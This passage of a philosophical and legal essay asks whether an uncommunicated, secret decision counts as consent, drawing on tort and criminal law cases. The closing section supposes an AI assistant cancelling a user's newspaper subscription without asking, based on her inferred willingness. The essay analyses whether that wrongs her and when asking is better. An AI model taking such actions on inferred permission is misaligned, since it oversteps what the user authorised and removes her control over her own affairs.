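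Manson's own theory also separates permission from knowledge. He imagines an owner who leaves a note saying that a friend may take her motorcycle. The friend never sees the note and takes the motorcycle anyway. Manson says that the friend is blameworthy but doesn't wrong the owner, because she had done her part by leaving the note. Suppose that Jane left a note for Jim on Monday and the wind blew it into a hedge. When he swims on Tuesday, he knows no more than he did in the original story and is just as presumptuous, but on Manson's theory he has her permission. He might at least have found the note, but it guided him no more than her silent decision did. Anyone who objects to secret consent because Jim couldn't have acted on it must also object to counting the lost note as consent.

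### Trying to tell someone

Victor Tadros, in *Wrongs and Crimes* (2016), also thinks a lost note can be enough for consent. In his view, consent requires an attempt to communicate but not *uptake*, the other person's recognition that consent has been given. Dougherty (2018), in *On Wrongs and Crimes*, examines Tadros's arguments in detail and is not persuaded, though he finds some of them promising.

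In one of Tadros's examples, Bill asks Sally on Monday whether he can borrow her car on Wednesday. She emails him on Tuesday to say yes, but he doesn't read the email until Thursday. Tadros thinks that Sally consented on Tuesday and that Bill found out later. If consent required uptake, she would have consented on Thursday, when it was too late to be of any use.

Dougherty replies with an argument about promises from the philosopher Hallie Liberto. Bertha writes to Adam promising to be monogamous, then spends a night with her former boyfriend before the letter arrives. Adam reads it and feels that she has broken her promise. Liberto agrees, but points out that Bertha would have broken no promise if she had retrieved the letter from the post office. So whether she was bound that night depends on whether Adam later reads the letter. Dougherty suggests that uptake could work retroactively for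 consent too. Bill's reading the email on Thursday would make it true that he was allowed to use the car on Wednesday.

This defends the uptake requirement against the example, but it means that whether Bill wrongs Sally on Wednesday can depend on whether he later deletes the email unread, even if he does exactly the same thing that day. It also means that he can have permission while he drives without knowing that he has it. Someone who accepts this can no longer object to secret consent just because the other person doesn't know about it at the time.

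Tadros's most general argument against uptake is that if consent exists partly so that people can control what others owe them, it shouldn't fail because someone was distracted or an email went astray. Dougherty accepts that an uptake requirement reduces this control, but distinguishes two kinds. *Negative autonomy* is the ability to make sure that one is not consenting, and *positive autonomy* is the ability to make sure that one is. If consent requires uptake, a person can't consent by accident, so she loses only some positive autonomy, which she can usually regain by sending another message. Dougherty suspects that the loss is small in practice, but admits that he can't show anyone who disagrees how much it matters. Mental-state theorists can also use Tadros's argument, since a person can make a decision without successfully communicating it.

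Tadros also describes a case in which Brenda tells Ahmed that she consents to sex, in a language she wrongly thinks he understands. He doesn't understand her, so they don't have sex. Tadros finds it very counterintuitive to deny that she consented, and thinks that both of them have an interest in her having done so, perhaps because of what it means for their relationship. Dougherty asks why they should care whether sex that never happened would have been permissible. They can value that she wanted him and tried to tell him. Even if it would be good for them that she consented, it doesn't follow that she did.

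So far, Tadros has argued only against requiring too much. To show that consent requires an attempt to communicate, he starts from the idea that a duty's main function is to constrain how people reason about what to do. If the captain of a sinking ship has a duty to choose survivors by a fair lottery, for example, she has to rule out rigging it to save her own child, however much she would value the result. Tadros infers that a person who consents must be trying to lift such a constraint from someone else's reasoning. The consenting person knows that she can't do this without communicating, and people can't intend what they believe to be impossible, so she must intend to communicate.

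On Tadros's theory, a person who thinks she is telepathic can consent by sending a thought, because she believes she is communicating. But the person in Hurd's example, who knows she can't communicate at all, could not consent, whatever she decided. Because the telepath can consent without doing anything outwardly, Dougherty classifies the theory as a sophisticated mental-state view. Tadros says he takes no strong stance between this theory and the view that consent requires no attempt to communicate.

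Dougherty finds two ways to understand the argument, and neither supports requiring only an attempt to communicate. If the argument is about what a consenter must have in mind, Ferzan is a counterexample. She thinks she can let a neighbour cross her lawn just by deciding to, so she can try to consent without trying to affect the neighbour's reasoning. If the argument is instead that people should be able to find out what duties they have, an unread email is not enough either, and Tadros should require uptake.

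Renzo makes a similar objection with the father who watches his estranged son on a security camera. It might be incoherent for the father to consent while intending to keep his consent secret, but he has no such intention, and he doesn't need to influence his son's reasoning to avoid being the victim of a theft. Renzo contrasts him with the bishop in *Les Misérables*, who can only forgive Jean Valjean after he has stolen the silver, whereas the father can prevent the wrong. Renzo argues that if consent exists to give people control over their lives, this is a reason to think the father has the power to do so.

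This control may not be very valuable. The father loses the money either way, and on Renzo's account his son still disrespects him. All he gains is that this disrespect isn't also a theft. Renzo replies that consent never does more than remove one particular wrong, even in ordinary cases. But in ordinary cases it also gets people things they want, such as operations and lifts to the airport. The father's case therefore shows that a silent power to consent could be worth having, but not that it is worth very much.

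### Posted letters, lost forms and foolish choices

Hurtig defends the mental-state view with cases in which the other person learns of the consent late or never. In one, two people can communicate only by post. One asks to stay at the other's house, and the owner writes back on Monday to say he is welcome. The guest reads the letter on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks the owner obviously consented on Monday and the guest found out on Wednesday. He also mentions a research volunteer who fills in a consent form that gets lost before anyone sees it, and a paralysed patient with a clear mind who agrees to an operation but can't tell the surgeon.

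Hurtig assumes that consent must be either a state of mind or a completed communication, so he counts any evidence against one view as evidence for the other. But Manson and Tadros hold neither view. They can say that the owner consented when he posted the letter and the volunteer when she filled in the form. Only the case of the paralysed patient supports the stronger claim that a person can consent without making or attempting any outward sign, and that case is similar to Hurd's disputed example.

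Hurtig is also an unusual ally, because he goes on to argue that consent doesn't change what anyone may do. He understands the ordinary view as the claim that valid consent can remove a decisive reason against an act, so that the reasons taken together no longer count against it. He describes a man who agrees to a large facial tattoo that is expensive, painful, ugly and permanent. It will upset the man's friends and family, and he will enjoy it only briefly. If the man doesn't realise that the reasons are against it, he lacks the knowledge that valid consent requires. If he does realise and agrees anyway, he is irrational, and so not competent to consent. Hurtig concludes that people can validly consent only to what there is already good reason to do, so there is never a decisive reason for their consent to remove.

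If he is right, neither Jane's decision nor her telling Jim about it would make Jim's swim permissible. But he expects too much of people. Competent adults often make foolish choices, and a surgeon or a tattooist needs their permission because they are entitled to choose badly. He also gives consent a larger role than most theorists do. Jane's consent removes Jim's duty to her. If Jim has a fever, he may still have decisive reason to stay out of the water, but he won't wrong her by getting in.

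Even so, Hurtig raises a problem for Wertheimer's objection. He finds it mysterious how anyone could create or remove a reason just by consenting, whether consent is a mental state or an act of communication. Most people don't find it mysterious that Jane can free Jim by saying "go ahead", but the words alone don't explain it, since she could say them while rehearsing a play. Part of any explanation will be that the pool is hers and that what happens to it is up to her. That makes it less puzzling that her decision should matter, and Wertheimer's opponents can ask what more she adds by communicating it.

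### Protecting the person who relies on a yes

Bolinger answers that people need to know when they have permission, and they can hear a voice. She uses the term *normative opacity* for the problem that Beth, her conscientious surgeon, faces if Arnold's permission depends on his state of mind. For this reason, she thinks communication must ordinarily be enough by itself. Theories like Dougherty's have the same problem, because requiring both a choice and a communication still makes Beth's permission depend on something she can't observe.

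Bolinger holds that people can communicate consent without intending to. People can learn from a smile that someone is pleased, even if she didn't mean to show it, and in parts of the American Midwest they can learn from a siren that a tornado is coming, unless it sounds at the hour of a weekly test. Behaviour signals consent when people in a community have learned to treat it as a sign of consent and can generally rely on it. To give permission, though, a signal must also be easy enough to avoid, and its meaning must be public knowledge. Someone who tells her flatmate, "Feel free to borrow my car for the weekend", can't complain when he takes it, even if she said it without thinking.

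These conditions also stop people from making up consent on someone else's behalf. Suppose the men in some society treat a woman's failure to fight back as consent. Bolinger says it can't be consent, however widely they believe it is, because resisting may be difficult or dangerous. A man who relies on this convention may not realise it is a bad one, but he still wrongs a woman who didn't consent, and he owes her something for it.

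A harder case for Bolinger is Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this means she is bidding. Bolinger thinks the auctioneer may put her down for a bid unless he can see that she doesn't understand. Otherwise, nobody at the auction could rely on a raised hand. But a bid is an offer to pay, so it is closer to a promise than to a permission. If Adele had raised her hand because of a cramp and the man beside her took this as permission to drink her coffee, we would be less inclined to say she had consented.

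Mental-state theorists can reduce Beth's risk in other ways. If Arnold lies about having agreed, he forfeits his claim under Renzo's rule. If he is honestly mistaken about his own mind, he could still have promised beforehand not to ask for compensation, and Hurd and Alexander accept that spoken promises bind. But mental-state theorists can't guarantee that Beth won't wrong Arnold by operating. Bolinger thinks that a conscientious surgeon would want that guarantee. Perhaps she would, but most surgeons already operate despite the chance of harming people through no fault of their own.

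More importantly for Jane and Jim, Bolinger argues against only half of the mental-state view, the claim that an inner choice is necessary for permission. She says explicitly that she hasn't tried to show that it isn't sufficient. She is right to stop there, because a hidden refusal can make Beth a wrongdoer without her knowing, while a hidden permission can only make someone innocent of a wrong he thought he was committing. If people need consent to protect them from wronging others by accident, Jane's secret decision doesn't undermine that protection.

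### Treating someone's consent as a limit

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, agrees with much of Bolinger's argument but thinks people want more from consent than safety. He imagines that Mary can raise a barrier between herself and her husband, Ted, by an act of will. Ted can touch her only when she lets him, and she decides whether he wrongs her by doing so. But Ted pays no attention to whether she consents. He tries to have sex with her whenever he likes, and she has to use the barrier to stop him. Mary has all the control she could want, but something is clearly wrong with their marriage.

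Healey thinks a *shared understanding* is missing. In a good relationship, Ted would treat Mary's consent as a limit on what he may do, both of them would believe that he did, and each would know that the other believed it. This understanding is valuable in itself as well as for what it prevents. Similarly, even if Dan has a good lock on his door, it matters to him that his friend Carla asks before she borrows a book his mother gave him. Healey uses this to explain how his concern differs from Bolinger's. If a court gave a third person the power to permit Arnold's operation, Beth could operate without risk of violating Arnold's rights, but she would not be guided by his own decision.

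He then suggests that consent in such relationships should be public, meaning that both people can observe the act that counts as consent and both know that they can. He compares it to a traffic light that one of them controls and both can see. He wants this to make a shared understanding easier to reach, but he does not make that understanding a condition of consent, because consent would then depend on what is in their minds and normative opacity would return.

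Someone who thinks consent is only about control might say that Ted is disrespectful, but that this is a separate complaint from sex without consent. Healey replies that Ted can avoid this disrespect only by letting Mary's consent guide him, so her interest in not being disrespected must help explain the rules of consent. That seems right, but Ted needs to care about Mary's choices whether her consent is a decision or a spoken word. If it is a decision, he should pay attention to whatever she does to show it, and ask her when he isn't sure. Couples can have this understanding without a rule that nothing private counts as consent, and the rule wouldn't make Ted any more considerate.

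Renzo adds that people who know each other well can sometimes reach a shared understanding without communicating. A brother may see that his sister has decided to let him use something of hers, and she may notice that he has seen it. Healey's argument is also of limited use against secret consent between strangers or neighbours, because he claims only that shared understanding matters in some relationships, especially between friends and sexual partners. He also warns that we can't simply derive the rules of consent from the values behind it. When Jim gets into the pool without a thought for what Jane wants, they lack a shared understanding on any theory of consent. Finding that he has also violated her right would identify another fault in him without giving them that understanding.

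### Permission that leaves something owing

Renzo thinks critics like Healey have noticed something real, and he tries to make room for it within the mental-state view. The estranged son has permission to take his father's money, but his father had to fit his will to what the son was going to do anyway. People normally want their decisions to guide what others do. Renzo therefore distinguishes *full* consent from *defective* consent. Both require the inner choice, but consent is full only if the other person is also responding to signs of that choice, which need not be attempts to communicate. Jane's silent decision gave Jim defective consent, because he took no notice of what she had decided.

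Defective consent still removes the other person's duty, but it leaves what Renzo calls a moral remainder. The son may have good reason to apologise, explain himself or even give the money back, although his father no longer has a right to demand any of these. Renzo finds the same pattern when someone forgives a person who has never apologised. The victim has given up her complaint, but the wrongdoer still ought to apologise. In another of his examples, a general sees that his angry troops are about to charge without waiting for him, so he quickly orders them to charge. The order is binding even though it doesn't guide what the troops do.

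Alexander and Ferzan would say that the son owes an apology because he is culpable, and that nothing is wrong with the consent itself. Renzo tests this by supposing that the son needs the money to prevent something terrible, so nobody could blame him for taking it. He would still owe his father an explanation, and culpability can't be the reason. We can ask the same about the Jim who has the wrong house number and swims in Jane's pool in good faith. If Jane has secretly decided to let him, he has neither violated her right nor done anything blameworthy. But when he finds out whose pool it is, he should surely say something to her. Renzo's distinction explains this, but ordinary politeness might too. We don't need a special kind of consent to explain why people apologise for sitting in someone else's seat on a train.

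The distinction helps anyone who finds secret consent hard to accept. They can feel that Jim still owes Jane something after Tuesday's swim without concluding that her decision had no effect. It may have removed his duty to stay out of the pool but left something else wrong between them.

### More than one way to consent

If consent serves several purposes, more than one thing may count as giving it. Healey sees no obvious reason to think that only one value lies behind consent, and expects different values to matter in different settings. Bolinger goes further. On her definition, a person consents if she meets the conditions of whatever theory best describes the central cases, or if she communicates that she has met them and doesn't cancel the message. Bolinger doesn't say which theory that is, but if it is the mental-state view, Jane can give Jim permission to swim either by deciding that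 he may or by telling him so.

This *pluralist* view fits many of the examples. The father can consent to his son's taking the money, Beth can rely on what Arnold tells her, and the boss may ride the motorcycle. The view also allows for the second, silent way of consenting that Hurd mentioned.

Franklin Miller and Wertheimer reached a similar result in 2009 with a different argument. Bolinger reports that they kept the word "consent" for something that requires an intention, but allowed a person to go ahead without it if he had treated the other fairly and responded reasonably to what he reasonably took to be her consent. Bolinger objects that permission based on consent would then no longer require consent. This objection seems to be about what to call the permission rather than whether Beth may operate.

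But pluralism makes it easier for people to lose the protection of their rights. If either a decision or a yes is enough, Jane keeps her claim against Jim only if she both decides against the swim and avoids saying anything that counts as permission. This matters much more for the woman who silently changes her mind during sex than for the owner of a pool, since the woman's earlier yes may still give her partner permission. A pluralist could require both a decision and a communication when the stakes are high and accept either when they are low, but then secret consent to sex would be impossible, as Dougherty has always said.

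Pluralists also have to decide what happens when a person's words and her decision conflict. In SUITOR, the woman has decided to allow the kiss but says she doesn't allow it. If either way of consenting is enough, the suitor has permission to ignore what she says, which few people will believe. A pluralist could add that an explicit no always overrides a private yes. This rule would give a better answer about the suitor, and about Sam, who carried on while Sue resisted him. But a pluralist who adds it has accepted that an inner choice is sometimes not enough, and can defend secret consent only for people who, like Jane, have said nothing either way.

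## Unspoken willingness in tort and criminal law, 1965 to 2026

American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is pluralist in roughly this way. A 2019 draft rule, printed in the ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, lists four kinds of consent, any one of which is enough to defeat a lawsuit. Simons, who led the drafting of the new Restatement volume that contains the rule, explains most of the terms in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. A person gives *actual consent* if she is willing for someone to do what he does to her. He has her *apparent consent* if he reasonably believes she is willing, even if he is mistaken. *Presumed consent* protects him in some cases where he knows she hasn't agreed but has no reason to think she would have refused. The fourth kind covers emergencies.

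Perhaps the most famous case of apparent consent is *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, decided in Massachusetts in 1891. A ship's surgeon vaccinated a passenger who had joined the queue and held out her arm. The court held that he was justified, whatever she privately felt. Outward signs of consent can therefore protect the person who relies on them, even if the other person was unwilling. Jim can't use this rule, because he had no reason to believe that Jane was willing. If she sued him, he would have to argue that her silent decision was actual consent.

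### The patient who forgot to mention his tonsils

A 1965 illustration in the Second Restatement supports this argument. A doctor operates on the inside of a patient's nose. The patient has had trouble with his tonsils and would like the doctor to remove them too, but forgets to mention it. The doctor removes them anyway while the patient is under anaesthetic. According to the Restatement, the patient's "actual willingness" is consent, and the doctor is not liable.

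The patient told nobody, so no outward expression of consent can explain this verdict. But it isn't clear that he decided anything. He desired the operation, which is not enough for consent on Hurd's or Alexander's view, though it might be on Westen's. He forgot to mention it, which suggests that he was planning to ask, and planning to give permission is different from giving it. He might have wanted to hear about the risks first.

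Simons finds the example "troubling" because, if a patient's unspoken wishes can protect a doctor from liability, doctors have less reason to ask. This practical concern may justify a special rule for medicine, but it doesn't show that the patient's willingness wasn't consent.

In the Restatement's other illustration, from 1979, the owner of a swimming pool tells one neighbour that all of them may use it. His permission is secret only from the man who swims there without knowing of it. Dougherty can accept the Restatement's verdict because he requires only some public behaviour when the stakes are low. He could also accept much of its definition of consent as "willingness in fact" that "need not be communicated to the actor", since a person can show her willingness without showing it to the actor. Only the tonsils illustration clearly goes further than his view allows, and the patient in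 that case may have wanted something without deciding on it.

Simons adds two cases of his own. In the first, Harry, an escape artist, announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. Penn, a jealous magician who hasn't heard the announcement, happens to come along and punches him. In the second, Bob tells his best friend that he would love to kiss Aya but is afraid to make the first move. Aya, who doesn't know this, kisses him on a dare before he can react. Simons thinks that Penn and Aya are both culpable, but that neither is liable for battery.

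Harry's case is like the pool case, because he announced his permission to other people. Bob's is more like the tonsils case, because although he told his friend what he wanted, he never considered whether Aya might kiss him without asking. Simons would prefer to treat actual consent as a decision rather than a "mere fleeting attitude of acquiescence", and by that definition Bob's consent is doubtful.

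Another of Simons's cases shows how secret willingness might fail to protect a defendant. Phil goes to a costume party where he expects to know nobody. He fondles a masked woman and rushes out of the room. She is his girlfriend, and she recognises him, so she finds it odd but doesn't mind. She later learns that he took her for a stranger. Simons thinks she could quite possibly win damages, because she was fundamentally mistaken about what Phil was doing. The same reasoning could limit secret consent more widely, because people who silently let something pass often assume that the other person knows he is welcome. Bob might have assumed that Aya had noticed his interest, and learning about the dare could change what he thinks he allowed.

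Tort law's willingness is also a less demanding state of mind than Alexander's waiver. Simons imagines a footballer who wrongly believes that he can sue anyone who injures him in an ordinary tackle, unless he has signed a release. The player doesn't intend to give up any legal right, but Simons thinks a court would rightly find that he consented. Alexander could reply that the player has given up his moral objection to tackles and is mistaken only about the law. That reply is harder to make about the Jane who lets Jim swim because shouting would wake the baby, since she intends to complain tomorrow. Yet she may count as willing under the Restatement's test.

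### The new rule and the missing cases

The Third Restatement keeps the idea that actual consent is a state of mind. Ferzan quotes a 2015 draft under which a person consents if she is "subjectively willing for that conduct to occur", even if she does not communicate this to the actor. According to *Torts*, the American Law Institute's publication page for the project, members did not vote on that section in 2015 but approved it when it came back in 2019 as section 13, leaving the editors free to adjust the wording. The 2019 version included a comment stating that actual consent does not require communicating willingness to the actor.

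The American Law Institute approved the last part of the project in May 2021 (*Restatement Third of Torts*, 2021) and announced the official text in April 2026 (*Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*, 2026). LexBlog printed the abstract of Simons's July article, which still describes actual consent as willingness.

For sexual conduct, however, the Restatement includes a rule that a pluralist might want to add. *A Negligence Claim for Rape*, an article co-written by one of the project's Associate Reporters, explains that the new text endorses "no means no". Where courts follow it, a plaintiff can win by proving that she expressed her unwillingness, even if she was privately willing. Sue, who resisted Sam while secretly wanting him to continue, could therefore win a suit against him, though she seems unlikely to bring one.

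No court seems to have applied the rule about uncommunicated consent. Simons looked for cases and found none, and Ferzan reports that the notes to the Second Restatement don't mention any either. We should expect this whether the mental-state view is true or false. Jane won't sue if she is happy about the swim. If she does sue, she has every reason to deny that she decided to allow it, and she is the only witness to that decision. Jim is unlikely to raise a decision he doesn't know about. Such a case would normally reach a court only if Jane had told somebody, and then her consent would no longer be wholly secret.

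The lack of cases weakens Ferzan's appeal to tort law as further support for the mental-state view. A Restatement is supposed to summarise what courts have decided, but there were no decisions on this point to summarise, so the rule reflects what its drafters believed. Simons also holds the mental-state view, and thanks Alexander, Ferzan and Westen for their advice. The 1965 drafters reached the same conclusion long before any of these four wrote about it. That gives the rule some independent support, but only from other lawyers thinking about invented cases.

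The rule does not extend to every branch of law. Simons thinks consent to a contract may well need to be communicated, because people rely on the public terms of an agreement. European data-protection law requires a clear affirmative act.

### Bink and Burnham

Criminal courts have come closer to deciding the question. In *People v. Bink* (1981), a prisoner in a New York jail told the police that another inmate, Bink, had forced him into sexual acts. The prisoner turned down protection and asked the police to watch the next incident. During that incident he outwardly refused, but he had privately agreed to go through with it. According to Ferzan, the court found that this private agreement prevented a conviction for rape. She thinks Bink could still have been guilty of an attempt.

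Ferzan compares this case with *People v. Burnham*, a California case from the 1980s, in which a husband forced his wife to work as a prostitute. The wife outwardly agreed to sex that she did not want to allow. Ferzan argues that in both cases the inner state better reflects what the person experienced, because Burnham's wife felt wronged and the prisoner did not.

*Burnham* shows only that an outward yes is not enough for consent, which Dougherty and most other behavioural theorists already believe. *Bink* is more relevant to secret consent, but it supports the mental-state view less than it seems to. The police knew about the prisoner's plan, so he had shown his willingness to somebody, though not to Bink. It is also doubtful that he gave up his objection, since he went through with the acts so that the police could collect evidence for his complaint. On Alexander's account, he put up with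 them without waiving anything, like the Jane who doesn't want to wake the baby. And someone who goes to such lengths to have his attacker prosecuted may well feel wronged. If the prisoner was free enough for his preference to count, the decision fits better with Westen's broader account, on which a person acquiesces in whatever he prefers in the circumstances.

Westen removes some of these doubts by inventing two cases based on the real ones. Susan's boyfriend threatens to beat her unless she lures a passer-by into the house and has oral sex with him. She hides her fear so well that the passer-by thinks she is attracted to him. In the other case, Mark's partner, a former detective, has tortured him into having sex and announces that he will do it again the next night. The police tell Mark that juries seldom convict without injuries or a videotape, so he fills the house with surveillance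 equipment and promises to call for help if he wants it. When the time comes, he considers calling, but decides to go through with it while pretending to be terrified. Westen compares the verdicts under the two definitions of consent:

| Defendant | Consent as an inner choice | Consent as an outward expression |
|---|---|---|
| Susan's boyfriend | Guilty of rape | Guilty of rape |
| The passer-by | Susan did not consent, but he is not guilty if he lacked a guilty mind | Not guilty, because Susan expressed consent to him |
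| Mark's partner | Guilty of attempted rape | Guilty of rape |

The convictions differ mainly in what to call the crime of Mark's partner. Westen thinks this depends on which harm a legislature wants the crime to record. Mark's partner shows contempt for his right to choose, which Westen calls a *dignitary* harm. Susan also suffers the *primary* harm of sex she has not freely chosen. A legislature that defines consent as an inner choice treats rape like murder, where an attacker whose victim survives is guilty only of an attempt. One that defines it as an expression treats rape more like theft, where someone who takes a bicycle meaning to keep it is guilty even if the owner gets it back an hour later.

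This explains why sensible legislatures might choose differently, but it also assumes part of the mental-state view. Someone who thinks Mark's spoken refusal kept his right intact will say that his partner fully violated that right, rather than merely tried to. Westen can reply that Mark did not suffer what Susan did. That seems true, but it may show only that some violations of the same right can be worse than others, as Dougherty said about Sid and Tony.

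### Canada's two questions

Canadian courts ask separately what the complainant decided and what the accused believed. In *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999), a man held a job interview with a seventeen-year-old woman in his van and then in his trailer. He touched her several times, stopping when she said no and then going further. She was frightened but tried not to show it. The trial judge acquitted him, finding that her behaviour amounted to implied consent. The Supreme Court of Canada convicted him, holding that whether she consented depended only on her state of mind, and that sexual assault law has no defence of implied consent.

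The accused's belief is relevant to whether he had a guilty mind. He can plead an honest mistake if he believed that the complainant had communicated her agreement through words or conduct, but not if he believed only that she was silently willing.

Sid and Sara are the shy couple in Dougherty's *Omission*. Under Canadian law, Sid has not committed the completed crime, because Sara is willing, so he needs no excuse. If she had been unwilling, he would have committed it, and his assumption that she would have spoken up would not have excused him. Canadian law therefore follows the mental-state view about whether there was consent. But like Dougherty, it holds that a man should wait for some communication, and he takes the risk of being wrong if he doesn't.

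Jesse Wall (2019), in *Justifying and Excusing Sex*, quotes a later decision of the same court, *R. v. J.A.* (2011), which treats consent as a state of mind that the complainant must have during the sexual activity. The court held that people cannot consent in advance to sexual acts that take place while they are unconscious. The law can thus treat consent as a state of mind and also require that state to last throughout the act. This requirement is stricter than the idea that Jane's decision on Monday still gives Jim permission if she is asleep when he swims.

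Other jurisdictions define consent as behaviour. Wall lists Minnesota, Vermont, Washington, Wisconsin and the District of Columbia, whose statutes refer to words or actions indicating agreement. A woman who is willing but doesn't show it has not consented under such a statute. Westen found in 2004 that most jurisdictions had not chosen either definition, and he suspected that many legislators had never noticed the difference.

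### The Model Penal Code

When the American Law Institute revised the sexual offences in the Model Penal Code, one draft made sex without communicated agreement a misdemeanour and sex despite a refusal a felony, as Ferzan reports. Bink would have been guilty of that felony, whatever the other prisoner had privately agreed to. When the Institute dropped the misdemeanour in 2016, it defined consent as willingness. This brought the code closer to the Restatement, as Ferzan had hoped. She had warned reformers against giving consent different meanings in tort and criminal law.

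The Institute adopted its revised provisions in 2022. Ben McJunkin explains in *Consent & Causation* (2026) that under the new text at least some sexual assaults require the defendant to have caused the sex by force, deception or extortion. He complains that liability under the code still depends mostly on whether valid consent was present, regardless of whether it influenced what happened.

### Whether consent has to help cause the act

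McJunkin observes that most American rape statutes treat the absence of consent as an *attendant circumstance*, a fact that must exist alongside the defendant's conduct but need not be connected with it. So if the woman was secretly willing, one element of the crime is missing, even if her willingness made no difference to the man.

McJunkin thinks that consent should clear a defendant only if it was a *proximate cause* of the sex, meaning roughly a cause that the law treats as responsible for the result. In a California case, a man posing as a doctor persuaded a woman that she had a dangerous disease and that sex with an anonymous donor would treat it. Under the law of consent, her agreement counted as valid. But when criminal courts decide who caused a result, they don't usually hold a person responsible for a choice that someone else obtained by fraud. McJunkin thinks rape law should use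 that standard, under which the impostor caused the sex.

He gives three reasons for requiring consent to be a cause. People control their sexual lives only if their choices affect what happens to them. Consent is supposed to change the other person's reasons, which it can do only if it motivates that person. And good sex is mutual, with each person responding to the other's agreement.

Secret consent usually fails this test. Jim would have swum on Tuesday whatever Jane had decided, so her decision did not help cause the swim. The prisoner in *Bink* is a more complicated case because he helped make the act possible by refusing protection. But his willingness gave Bink no reason to act, since Bink believed he was forcing the prisoner. Sara might be an exception. If she would have objected had she been unwilling, her willingness explains her silence, which led Sid to go on. Her consent could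 then have helped cause the sex even though she never communicated it.

Wall reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from the idea that a justification works only for someone who acts on it. A woman's inner willingness can be a good reason for what a man does, but it justifies him only if he acts for that reason, and Wall thinks he can do so only if she expresses it. His argument depends on the claim that sexual penetration is a wrong in itself and so needs a justification every time. Mental-state theorists can deny that claim and reply that if consent removes the duty, a willing woman's partner has nothing to justify, just as Jim needs no justification for swimming in his own pool. Even if Wall is right about justification, a man could learn of the woman's decision from a friend of hers and act on that.

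McJunkin's test also has an awkward result when consent is spoken. Suppose a woman says yes and means it, but her partner isn't listening and would have gone ahead anyway. Because her yes didn't motivate him, it apparently could not clear him under the test. He sounds like a bad partner, but many people would hesitate to call him a rapist. McJunkin could partly avoid this result, because he would define rape as causing sex by particular wrongful means, such as force or fraud. Someone who used none of them might have committed no crime, whether or not the woman's consent motivated him. Sam would still be guilty because he overcame Sue's resistance by force, and her secret willingness would be no defence.

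## Whether an AI may act on willingness it has inferred

Jim swam without any idea of what Jane had decided. An AI system might have a fairly good idea, because it can read much of what a person writes. Suppose Jane gives an AI assistant access to her email so that it can sort her messages and pay her bills. The messages show that she pays $30 a month for an online newspaper she hasn't opened since the spring, and that she has complained to her sister about the price. The assistant concludes that she is willing to have it cancel the subscription, and cancels it without asking.

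Hurd, Alexander, Westen and Ferzan developed their definitions of consent for what people may do to one another, so applying them to an assistant extends them to a new kind of case. It also requires an assumption about who has a duty to Jane. If software can't have duties, the company that runs the assistant has a duty not to let it cancel her subscriptions without her consent, and we can ask whether the company broke it.

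### Three versions of the cancellation

In the first version, Jane decided on Sunday that the assistant could cancel the newspaper, but she told nobody. On Alexander's account she has given up her objection, so the assistant violates no right of hers when it cancels the newspaper on Monday. The company may still be culpable, as Jim was, if it let the assistant act on flimsy evidence.

But Jane has to have decided that the assistant may cancel the paper. If she had only decided to cancel it herself, she would have made a plan without permitting anyone else to carry it out. She might want to copy some recipes from the archive first, or ring the publisher to see whether it offers her a discount to stay. So even an email in which she writes that she is definitely going to cancel doesn't show that the assistant may do it for her.

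In the second version, Jane has never thought about the matter but would have said yes at once if the assistant had asked. This is only hypothetical consent, so on the mental-state view the company violates her claim, however pleased she is to save the money.

In the third version, she only dislikes the price. She keeps the subscription because her father reads the paper on her account, a fact she has never mentioned in an email. None of the four theorists should say that she has consented. Westen comes closest, because he counts an unconditional desire for an act as acquiescence in it, but Jane desires a cheaper newspaper.

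A behavioural theorist thinks the company wrongs Jane in all three versions, unless something she did counts as permission. A mental-state theorist thinks the company wrongs her in the second and third versions but not in the first.

### What a preference model predicts

The assistant can't observe Jane's decisions, so it has to rely on something like a *preference model*, a program that learns from records of what people chose, bought or liked and predicts what a particular person will choose or like. A prediction that Jane would click "yes" if asked is evidence for the second version, and a prediction that she would be happier without the monthly bill is evidence for the third, but neither is a prediction that she has already decided anything.

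The records probably also contain few examples of the first version, because people who decide something and keep it to themselves leave little trace of it. Suppose Jane had decided on Sunday, for no particular reason, to keep the newspaper. Her past purchases and her complaint to her sister would be the same, so the model would make the same prediction. For this reason, Renzo denied that Katya acted on her absent neighbour's consent when she propped up his porch.

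Sometimes the evidence is better. Jane might have written to her sister, "The assistant can cancel it, for all I care." That is good reason to believe she has given up her objection. But she has also shown her decision to somebody, and for low-stakes matters Dougherty requires only some public behaviour. The best evidence of an unannounced decision will therefore often meet his requirement too. The two views differ on what an assistant may do mainly when its evidence doesn't express permission, as when Jane opens the cancellation page late one night and closes it again.

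### Acting, asking and leaving it alone

We can state the difference more exactly. Let *W* be 1 if Jane has waived her objection to the assistant's cancelling the newspaper, and 0 if she hasn't. Let *S* be 1 if she has given a sign that counts as permission, and 0 if she hasn't. The theories then disagree about when the cancellation is permissible on the facts:

- On the mental-state view, it is permissible when *W* = 1.
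- On Bolinger's view, it is ordinarily permissible when *S* = 1.
- On Dougherty's view, it is permissible when *W* = 1 and *S* = 1.

The assistant can usually check *S* by looking at Jane's messages and settings, but it can only estimate *W*. Dougherty's rule also includes *W*, but it requires the assistant to do nothing until it finds a sign. The mental-state rule has no such requirement, so someone who holds it also needs to say what the assistant may do on its evidence. Alexander, Hurd and Westen counted Sam as culpable if he saw a significant risk that Sue wasn't consenting, but "significant" doesn't specify how large the risk must be.

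One way to find out is to compare costs. Let *p* be the assistant's credence that *W* = 1, meaning how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that cancelling is worth 10 to Jane if she has waived her objection and does 100 of harm if she hasn't, and that a question costs her 1 in time and irritation. Suppose also that she answers truthfully. The numbers are invented, but they fit a case where a mistake is much worse than a missed saving. The expected values are:

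- Leaving the subscription alone: 0
- Asking first: 10*p* − 1
- Cancelling without asking: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

Asking is better than leaving it alone when 10*p* is more than 1, which means *p* is above 0.1. Cancelling without asking is better than asking when 100(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 0.99. Between those two values, the assistant should ask.

| Credence that she has waived | Leave it alone | Ask first | Cancel without asking | Best choice |
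|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −94.5 | Leave it alone |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | −45 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 0 | 8.95 | 9.45 | Cancel |

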